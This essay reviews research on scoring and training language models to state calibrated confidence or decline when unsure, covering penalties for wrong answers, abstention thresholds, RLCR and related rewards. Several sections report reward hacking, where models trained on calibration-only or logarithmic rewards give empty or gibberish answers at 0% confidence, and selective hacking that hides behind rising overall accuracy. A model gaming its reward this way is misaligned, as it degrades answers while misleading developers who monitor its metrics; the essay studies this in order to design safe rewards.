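| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

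On the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both models are told to guess, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary test came from declining to guess. The example also slightly weakens the argument, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to guess lowered its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding separate tests for honesty while leaving these tests unchanged would not be enough, because a model that declines when unsure would still score worse on nearly all the tests that people look at. They also object to using calibration error to measure fabrication. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reports calibration error next to accuracy, but a model that answered "asdf" to every question with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration error,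 and a model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would get the worst possible one. Kalai and colleagues would often rather withhold a doubtful answer than label it as doubtful, because some users ignore warnings.

### The penalty

Their scoring gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Someone whose answer has a chance p of being right expects

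p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 version misprints the 3 as a 2.) With a threshold of 75%, someone who is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. Someone who is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

This also stops the "asdf" trick, because gibberish now loses 3 points and declining scores 0. Anyone who answers should give the answer they think most likely, since the expected score rises with p. But the rule is proper without being strictly proper. The best choice between answering and declining depends only on whether p is above t, so a person who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure submit the same response.

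The American SAT used to penalise wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, where models repair software, to state the penalty in each question. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adjust to it, so whether a bold model outscores a cautious one depends on the penalty chosen. If the question states it, a single model can be the best at every threshold t by declining more often as t rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it by counting right and wrong answers at each threshold, without grouping differently worded answers.

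### Do models obey a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four models. They also had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised all four models' scores, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55.

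I think the precaution helps more because wrong answers are penalised than because the question states the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the question, the precaution still raised all four scores (for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.43 to 0.52). They also report that it helps when the question states a penalty of zero, but the model then never declines and only picks the better of its two answers.

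Announcing the penalty helped models that weren't using the precaution. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. They still guessed too much when the penalty was higher. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution and would have done better by declining every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They gave 11 leading models of the time questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either number. A model that gets 10% wrong at a penalty of 100 scores about −9 points per question. SimpleQA asks about more obscure facts,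 which may be why models tested on it declined more readily.

### AA-Omniscience and the choice of threshold

Some current tests penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on factual questions from many fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A model that declines every question scores 0. Soon after the test's launch, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13.

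Scores have since risen a lot. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis reported scores of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the increase comes from better knowledge, since the highest accuracy of any model rose from 57% in Artificial Analysis's April figures to 68%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's not-correctly-answered questions on which it guessed instead of declining. In late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, though it wasn't among the top three on the index. A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%.

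An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the threshold. Suppose a cautious model gets 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and a bolder one gets 65% right and 17% wrong. The bolder model scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty. At the index's penalty of 1, the cautious model leads by 54 to 48, and at a penalty of 3 it leads by 44 to 14. The order flips at a penalty of 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of one third.

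Ideally, the threshold t would reflect the harm of a mistake, since a made-up weight limit for a lift matters more than a made-up acronym. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical to work out for every question and user, so they accept arbitrary or even random thresholds, as long as the question states them. In the *Nature* version, they concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that does is less like ordinary use.

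### Averaging over every threshold

A designer who can't choose one threshold can use all of them. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct. At each threshold t, the scorer counts the answer if q is at least t and otherwise treats the model as having declined. The reward is the average score over all thresholds.

The original penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rescale the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Answering is still worthwhile only when p is above t, because its expected reward is 2p − 1. If every threshold counts equally, the average rewards are

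right: q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

wrong: −q + (q − q²) = −q².

The expected reward is 2pq − q², or p² − (q − p)², which is highest at q = p. An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best to give the answer it considers most likely. A model that is 60% sure and says so earns 0.36 on average, while answering "asdf" with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues reach the same formula by a quite different argument in their combined reward, which adds a Brier score to the correctness reward.

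Thresholds don't have to count equally. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, go back to the original penalties and give each threshold a weight w(t). A right answer then earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to q, and a wrong answer loses the integral of w(t) · t/(1 − t) over the same range. When q rises slightly, the expected reward changes at the rate

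w(q) · [p − (1 − p) · q/(1 − q)] = w(q) · (p − q)/(1 − q).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so any continuous weight that is positive everywhere and has a finite integral gives a strictly proper rule.

| Weight on threshold t | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 2q − q² | −q² |
| 1 | q | q + ln(1 − q) |
| 1/t, for t above a small ε | ln(q/ε) | ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) |
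| A single threshold t | 1 if q ≥ t, otherwise 0 | −t/(1 − t) if q ≥ t, otherwise 0 |

The first row is the equal-weight rule of Wu and colleagues, because their rescaling multiplies the stakes at each threshold by 2(1 − t). The third row is the logarithmic rule with a fixed bonus for a correct answer, and it applies when q is at least ε. The last row is the original penalty, which is proper but not strictly proper.

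The same report is best under all these rules, but the penalty for missing it differs. Someone who is 80% sure but says 99% loses 0.04 points on average under the first rule and 0.41 under the second. If they say 61% instead, they lose 0.04 and 0.06. A designer still has to choose a rule, but a poor choice of weights no longer makes honest reports score worse than dishonest ones.

### Training with the averaged reward

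Wu and colleagues first tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, directly on the stated penalties. For each maths problem, they drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and wrote it into the question. The threshold had little effect on the model's behaviour. On competition problems, the model declined about as often at low thresholds as at high ones, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

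They blame noise in the training signal. The penalty may also be a cause, because t/(1 − t) has an infinite average when t is uniform. A model that hasn't yet learned to read t from the question therefore scores best by declining every question.

Training on a stated probability worked much better. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the ECE. The last column shows how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model declines to answer if its confidence is below a threshold. It is the logarithm of the improvement factor, averaged over thresholds, so zero means no improvement.

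| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain from declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.101 |
| Qwen 4B, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.802 |
| Qwen 4B, logarithmic version | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 1.097 |
| Qwen 4B, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 1.202 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.207 |

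The critic is a second network that many training recipes already use to predict the reward. It doesn't require the model to state a probability, and here it had the best calibration. The small model also separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 does, although GPT-5 solves far more problems. There were only 100 problems, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from the small differences in accuracy between the Qwen versions.

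Wu and colleagues then tested the maths-trained models on SimpleQA without further training. The equal-weight version answered 5.8% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.459, down from 0.821 for the original model and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. This is a large improvement, which Wu and colleagues describe as a transferable skill, but an average gap of about 46 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still very poor calibration. The similar result for Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly reflects that model's own overconfidence. The critic's estimate transferred worse, with an error of 0.665.

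### Reinforced hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues keep the plain penalty for wrong answers and train a separate model for each penalty size. Their method, reinforced hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). They first trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, it got about 84% of the puzzles right and almost never declined. With a penalty of 1, about 95% of the answers it gave were right. That share rose to more than 99% with a penalty of 10, but with a penalty of 20 the model declined every puzzle.

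The model with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. Around training step 80, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it had learned to attempt most of them, declining only 10%, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones.

On harder competition maths, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trade-off was more gradual.

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
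|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 seems worthwhile, since it nearly halves the wrong answers and reduces right ones by only about one percentage point. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to get the whole range of behaviour from one model by stating a random penalty in each training problem, as Wu and colleagues had done with t. Limiting the penalties to between 0 and 10 may have helped, because this model did decline more as the stated penalty rose. But its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall.

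### What a declined answer hides

The last row of that table also shows that declining loses right answers. Compared with training without a penalty, a penalty of 10 removes about 9 points of wrong answers and 26 points of right ones, so roughly three in four of the withheld answers would have been right. Withholding them is correct at a threshold of 91%, but a user who can check an answer in a minute would much rather see it. The user also can't tell from "I don't know" whether the model had a 75% guess or no idea at all.

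Mohamadi and colleagues recover some of these answers by asking again. A question goes first to the model with the highest penalty. If that model declines, the question goes to the model with the next-highest penalty, and so on down to the one that always answers. On the competition maths, this cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per question, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the model without a penalty got 91.05%. The cascade also brings back wrong answers, which it gives on 9.96% of questions. Leaving out the last model reduces this to 6.86%, with 4.6% of questions declined. Which model answered can serve as a rough confidence level.

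Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, because people also hedge, leave out details or ask a question back. They are wary of attaching a number to every answer, since people don't want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of a birthday. But a stated probability would let the model still give its guess and let each user apply their own threshold. It may not be the best way to decide when to decline. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained to decline, with one trained to state its confidence, which declined whenever that confidence was too low. On the competition maths, the two approaches did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty. When mistakes were penalised, the models trained to decline scored higher, especially when the penalty was large.

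## Scoring one answer together with its stated probability

Instead of declining when it is unsure, a model can give its best guess with a probability. Damani and colleagues argue that one free-text answer and one number are enough to train a model to be both accurate and calibrated, provided the reward also pays for being right. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of that confidence:

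right: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −q²

Averaging a penalty for wrong answers over every threshold led to the same formula, so the expected total is again

p² − (q − p)²,

and the model does best to give its likeliest answer and state q = p. The correctness reward achieves this by adding p to the Brier score's expected value, which turns an honest forecaster's −p(1 − p) into p². A best guess with a 50% chance of being right and a runner-up with a 20% chance, which earned −0.25 and −0.16 under the Brier score alone, now earn 0.25 and 0.04, while gibberish at 0% still earns 0.

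### How large the correctness bonus must be

The same approach works with other calibration scores if the bonus for a right answer is large enough. Suppose the reward is a bonus λ for a right answer plus a proper score S. An honest model then expects

W(p) = λp + p · S(p, right) + (1 − p) · S(p, wrong).

When p rises slightly, the model is right a little more often and also states a slightly higher confidence. The change in stated confidence has almost no effect on the expected reward, because an honest report is already at the peak. The slope of W is therefore λ + S(p, right) − S(p, wrong), and if it is ever negative, the model can gain by choosing a less likely answer. As stated confidence rises, a proper score never pays less for a right answer or more for a wrong one, so the slope is lowest at p = 0. The condition is

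λ ≥ S(0, wrong) − S(0, right).

The right-hand side is the score for a wrong answer with a stated probability of 0%, minus the score for a right answer with the same stated probability. This difference is 0 − (−1) = 1 for the Brier rule and 1 − 0 = 1 for the spherical rule, so a bonus of 1 is just enough for both. For the logarithmic rule the difference is infinite, so no bonus is enough.

The table shows an honest model's expected score when the bonus is 1. The last column counts the Brier term twice, which doubles the required bonus.

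| Chance of being right | Brier | Spherical | Logarithmic | Doubled Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (gibberish) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 1.02 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the expected reward falls until p reaches about 27% and returns to zero at about 65%. A model that is less than 65% sure of its best guess therefore gets a higher expected reward by writing gibberish and stating 0%. With the doubled Brier term, the same is true below 50%.

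Clipping the model's confidence to between ε and 1 − ε makes the logarithmic rule usable, provided the bonus is at least ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 4.6 when ε is 1%. A designer can also keep the bonus at 1 and scale down the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues allow confidences from 1/202 to 201/202 and multiply the score by about 0.19, which just meets the condition.

Rewarding Doubt (Stangel et al., 2025) uses a clipped logarithmic score with no correctness bonus. Clipping limits the loss from a confident mistake, but gibberish at the lowest confidence still scores higher than an honest guess. Damani et al. report that Stangel et al. found accuracy doesn't fall if the reward applies only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence. Training then doesn't adjust the answer, so the reward can't teach the model to answer worse or better.

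Tan and colleagues extend the condition to cases where the reward for a right answer varies with the stated confidence. They call a reward hackable if a model that states its confidence honestly can get a lower expected reward from an answer that is more likely to be right, and safe otherwise. They prove that a smooth reward is safe exactly when it is proper and gives a right answer stated with almost no confidence at least as much as a wrong one. A designer whose smooth reward is proper therefore only has to check it near zero confidence. They also prove that every safe reward is an average over thresholds for declining to answer, plus a constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

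### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. They tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

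| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
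| RLCR with the logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Brier score only, confidence part | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Brier score only, whole response | 0% | 0.00 | none | 0% | 0.00 | none |

The model trained for correctness nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but did worse on unfamiliar questions, and it requires running two large models.

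On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of the correctness-trained model, but it still averaged 0.21. It ranged from 0.06 on TriviaQA to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA. RLCR got only 12% of the SimpleQA questions right and 91% of the CommonsenseQA ones. Errors that large are only possible if the model was mostly too confident on SimpleQA and not confident enough on CommonsenseQA, so it had not adjusted its confidence enough to how hard each set was. The correctness-trained model's error on CommonsenseQA was only 0.09, because it always sounded sure and happened to be right about 91% of the time.

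Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. Accuracy on maths was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, while RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR but was better at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched this after Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 examples of good analyses written by a stronger model. But the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions then fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR, and it often worked out the right answer but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

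The benefit also depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 when trained with RLCR and 0.38 when trained with the correctness reward. Qwen3-8B benefited less, with errors of 0.23 and 0.36, even though it was more accurate to begin with.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward, and a smaller part comes from the written analysis. Requiring the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Making the RLCR model skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, but shortened its responses by more than half.

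One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-trained model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", noted that this was not a well-known name in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. Its answer is as baseless as the other model's, and users get a warning only if they read the stated confidence along with the name.

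### Confidences that add up to more than 1

Damani and colleagues also asked the models each question several times, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer to each of these questions can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, but still lower than the correctness-trained model's.

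If a model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to a question add up to more than 1, at least one of them is too high, whichever answer is right. The reward can't detect this because it scores each response separately, even if the model assigns 70% to Canberra in one response and 70% to Sydney in the next.

Repeated answers are still useful. The RLCR model was more accurate when Damani and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence than when they used an ordinary majority vote. Averaging several confidences for the same answer also modestly improved the Brier score.

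### Models that learn to answer badly

The last row of the RLCR table shows the clearest case of confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues continued training the correctness-trained model on the Brier score alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell from 63% to zero and its calibration became perfect. When they applied the score only to the confidence part of the response, the model kept its accuracy, but the AUROC of 0.53 means it had barely learned which of its answers were wrong.

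They also tested the logarithmic score with a bonus of 1 on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could instead answer −1 with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right, while the model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

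But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of hacking. The test may have been too easy to reveal hacking, since every question came with the paragraphs needed to answer it. A model that gave up only on questions with missing evidence would have lost little accuracy there.

Tan and colleagues did find this selective hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, with different rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. The table shows the share of correct answers on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on parts of two maths datasets.

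| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | medium | hard | DeepMath: medium | BigMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bonus of 1, logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Bonus of 1, doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
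| Bonus of 1, Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Bonus of 1, reduced logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 31.4% |

Without a correctness bonus, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set. With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The logarithmic version lost more at every level, as expected from its higher break-even point of 65%. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Accuracy with the two safe rewards at the bottom stayed close to accuracy with the correctness reward.

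The break-even points don't fully explain these results. On DeepMath both hackable rewards led to total collapse, but on the hard BigMath problems the doubled Brier term did almost no damage, even though the model solved fewer than a third of them. This is possibly because hard sets mix problems the model can nearly always solve with problems it never can. Giving up on the problems it never solves would not lower accuracy, and the reward would not favor giving up on the others.

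Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking is hard to notice, because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy and calibration error could mistake this for success.

Sometimes a designer may want the model to give up on doubtful questions. For this, Tan and colleagues propose taking a safe reward and subtracting its value at a chosen confidence t, separately for right and wrong answers. Applied to RLCR, this changes an honest model's expected reward from p² to

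(p − t)²,

which falls until p reaches t and then rises. They describe t as the confidence below which the model should abstain, but the formula gives a higher threshold. Gibberish at 0% now earns t², so an honest answer is worthwhile only when p is above 2t. With t at 30%, a model that is 50% sure expects 0.04 from answering and 0.09 from giving up. A designer who wants a threshold of 30% would have to set t at 15%.

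It also isn't clear how to score "not enough information" when the evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should give that reply with 100% confidence or offer a speculative answer at nearly 0%. In their experiments, as in those on RLCR, an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer, so a model gets no credit for correctly replying that the evidence is missing.

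### Choosing among the safe rewards

The safe rewards differ in how they penalise stated confidences above and below p. As the stated confidence q increases, the expected reward changes at the rate (p − q) · v(q), where v(q) is positive and depends on the rule. For RLCR, v is always 2, so overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 20 points. Understating lowers it more if v is larger at low confidences, and overstating lowers it more if v is larger at high confidences.

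Tan and colleagues use this to build a range of safe rewards, where the parameter k sets how far each one leans. The table shows the expected loss for a model that is 70% sure but states 90% or 50%.

| Reward | v(q) is proportional to | Loss for stating 90% | Loss for stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident, k = 1000 | 1/(1 + kq) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfident, k = 4 | 1/(1 + kq) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
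| RLCR | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfident, k = 4 | 1/(1 + k(1 − q)) | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| q if right, q + ln(1 − q) if wrong | 1/(1 − q) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A model that could match p exactly would state the same confidence under all of these rewards except the first. Trained models can't, and they mostly erred in the direction the reward favored. On BigMath, the correctness reward left the model most overconfident and the k = 1000 reward slightly less so, while RLCR and the last reward in the table produced good calibration. The trend was similar on other datasets and with two other models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to write its answer in the required format.

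A safe reward can still lower accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22.6% of the medium DeepMath problems when trained with the last reward in the table, compared with 39.4% when trained with the correctness reward. The last reward gives no incentive to answer badly, so the drop must have come from the training process. The steep penalty for confident mistakes may have contributed.

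The spherical rule also meets the bonus condition. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, preferred it for diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, often changing their answer along the way. The model doesn't state a probability. Wang and colleagues calculate a confidence c from the semantic entropy of its intermediate answers, so a model that keeps the same answer throughout gets c = 1. They compared four ways to combine c with correctness and report that the spherical rule did best overall.

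Across two models, four maths sets and three response lengths, the spherical version had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in 11 of 24 comparisons. Its average accuracy was 63.1%, only slightly above the 63.0% from multiplying correctness by c. It also isn't the proper spherical rule, because it adds c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. A model therefore gets a higher reward for giving a wrong answer consistently than for wavering over it. The experiment supports rewarding consistency in these models, but it doesn't show that the spherical rule improves calibration.

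### One guess about the future

Forecasting is a natural test for this kind of reward, since even a very good forecaster can't be certain. Chandak and colleagues derive the RLCR reward from the many-outcome Brier rule. The forecaster names one answer with probability q, and the scorer assumes 0% for every other possible answer. If the named answer is right, the squared errors add up to (1 − q)². If it is wrong, they add up to q² for the named answer plus 1 for the true one. Subtracting each sum from 1 gives exactly the RLCR reward. The correctness bonus in RLCR therefore matches the penalty of 1 in the full Brier rule for leaving out the true answer.

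Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that unnamed answers are usually not impossible, but treating them as impossible doesn't stop the Brier rule from rewarding honest probabilities. The rule adds up a separate error for each answer, so the best probability to state for the named answer doesn't depend on what the scorer assumes about the others. The same assumption doesn't work for the other two rules. The many-outcome spherical rule would give q/√(q²) = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the same as the correctness reward, and the logarithmic rule would give an infinite penalty for every wrong guess.

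To get enough questions, Chandak and colleagues had language models write them from about 248,000 news articles. One question was who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. They removed ambiguous questions and ones that gave away the answer, which left about 52,000. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the remaining questions, with excerpts from news published at least a month before each outcome.

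One study compared three rewards on 207 separate questions. Training for correctness alone left the model with a negative average score on the RLCR formula, so it would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time. The RLCR reward improved both calibration and accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Adding a second correctness reward reduced this to about 4% and raised accuracy further, without lowering the calibration reward.

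"Unknown" at 0% confidence earns no reward, while a guess with honestly stated confidence p earns p² on average, so this isn't strictly confidence reward hacking. But a model that is 5% sure expects only 0.0025 from guessing, which gives it very little reason to try. Even if the guess is right, the RLCR reward is only about 0.10. The second correctness reward raises this to about 1.10 and the expected reward to 0.0525. It doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. Chandak and colleagues think the larger reward encourages the model to explore on hard questions, where it would otherwise stop looking for an answer.

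In a smaller experiment with 20,000 free-text questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the average on the RLCR formula rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model with 22.4% accuracy that always stated a probability of 22.4% would average only 0.050, so this model's stated probabilities were higher on average for its correct forecasts than for its wrong ones. Training on yes-or-no questions alone raised the average only to 0.004.

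The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On 302 new free-text questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better average score under the RLCR formula than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than the other large models in the comparison. Its calibration also improved on tests of facts and reasoning that didn't involve forecasting.

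The results on consistency are less clear. Chandak and colleagues used two measures of contradiction to check whether the model's probabilities for related yes-or-no questions were consistent. They report improvements of 44% and 19% in their main text, but 15% and 4% in their detailed results. On questions that pair an event with its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 1, contradictions increased by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other.

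Under this reward, a forecaster that gives 40% to one candidate and 35% to another can report only the first, and earns nothing for the second. Chandak and colleagues say that the forecaster should ideally report every guess it gives some probability, but they leave this to future work.

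## Scoring a list of answers with a probability for each

A forecaster who gives 40% to one answer and 35% to another can report both in a list, and the second answer can change what a user should do. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor considering both orders a blood count and a urine test. If the doctor is told only "appendicitis, 55%", they know that something else is quite likely, but not what else to test for.

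Users could look for the runner-up by asking the same question several times, but models trained to give one correct answer tend to repeat the same answers. When Puri and colleagues drew 30 answers to each medical question from such a model, they got about four different ones. A model trained to give three answers per response gave about eight different ones for each question in ten responses.

People worked on scoring self-written lists long before language models. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted exams on which students get their best expected score only by stating honest probabilities, a property now called strictly proper. The second part of the paper covers questions where students supply the possible answers themselves, and shows that a "minor modification" of a proper rule is enough. Shuford adds in *How to Shorten a Test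 and Increase Its Reliability and Validity* that people are unlikely to think of more than five possible answers to such a question. A language model can list hundreds and will still leave some out.

### The three rules on an unfinished list

Suppose a forecaster gives A a 50% chance, B a 20% chance, and spreads the other 30% thinly over many answers, but lists only a few answers with their probabilities. The scorer can treat every unlisted answer as having a 0% chance, or add a "none of these" option that gets the leftover probability and counts as correct when no listed answer is correct.

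With zeros for the unnamed answers, the Brier rule gives the single-answer RLCR reward, added up over the list:

2q(right) − Σ qᵢ²,

where q(right) is the probability stated for the right answer, or 0 if the list doesn't include it. The expected reward is

Σ pᵢ² − Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²,

with both sums running over the named answers only. Honest probabilities are therefore still best, and each named answer adds its squared probability. Naming A earns 0.25, and naming A and B earns 0.29. Thirty more answers at 1% each would add only 0.003 between them.

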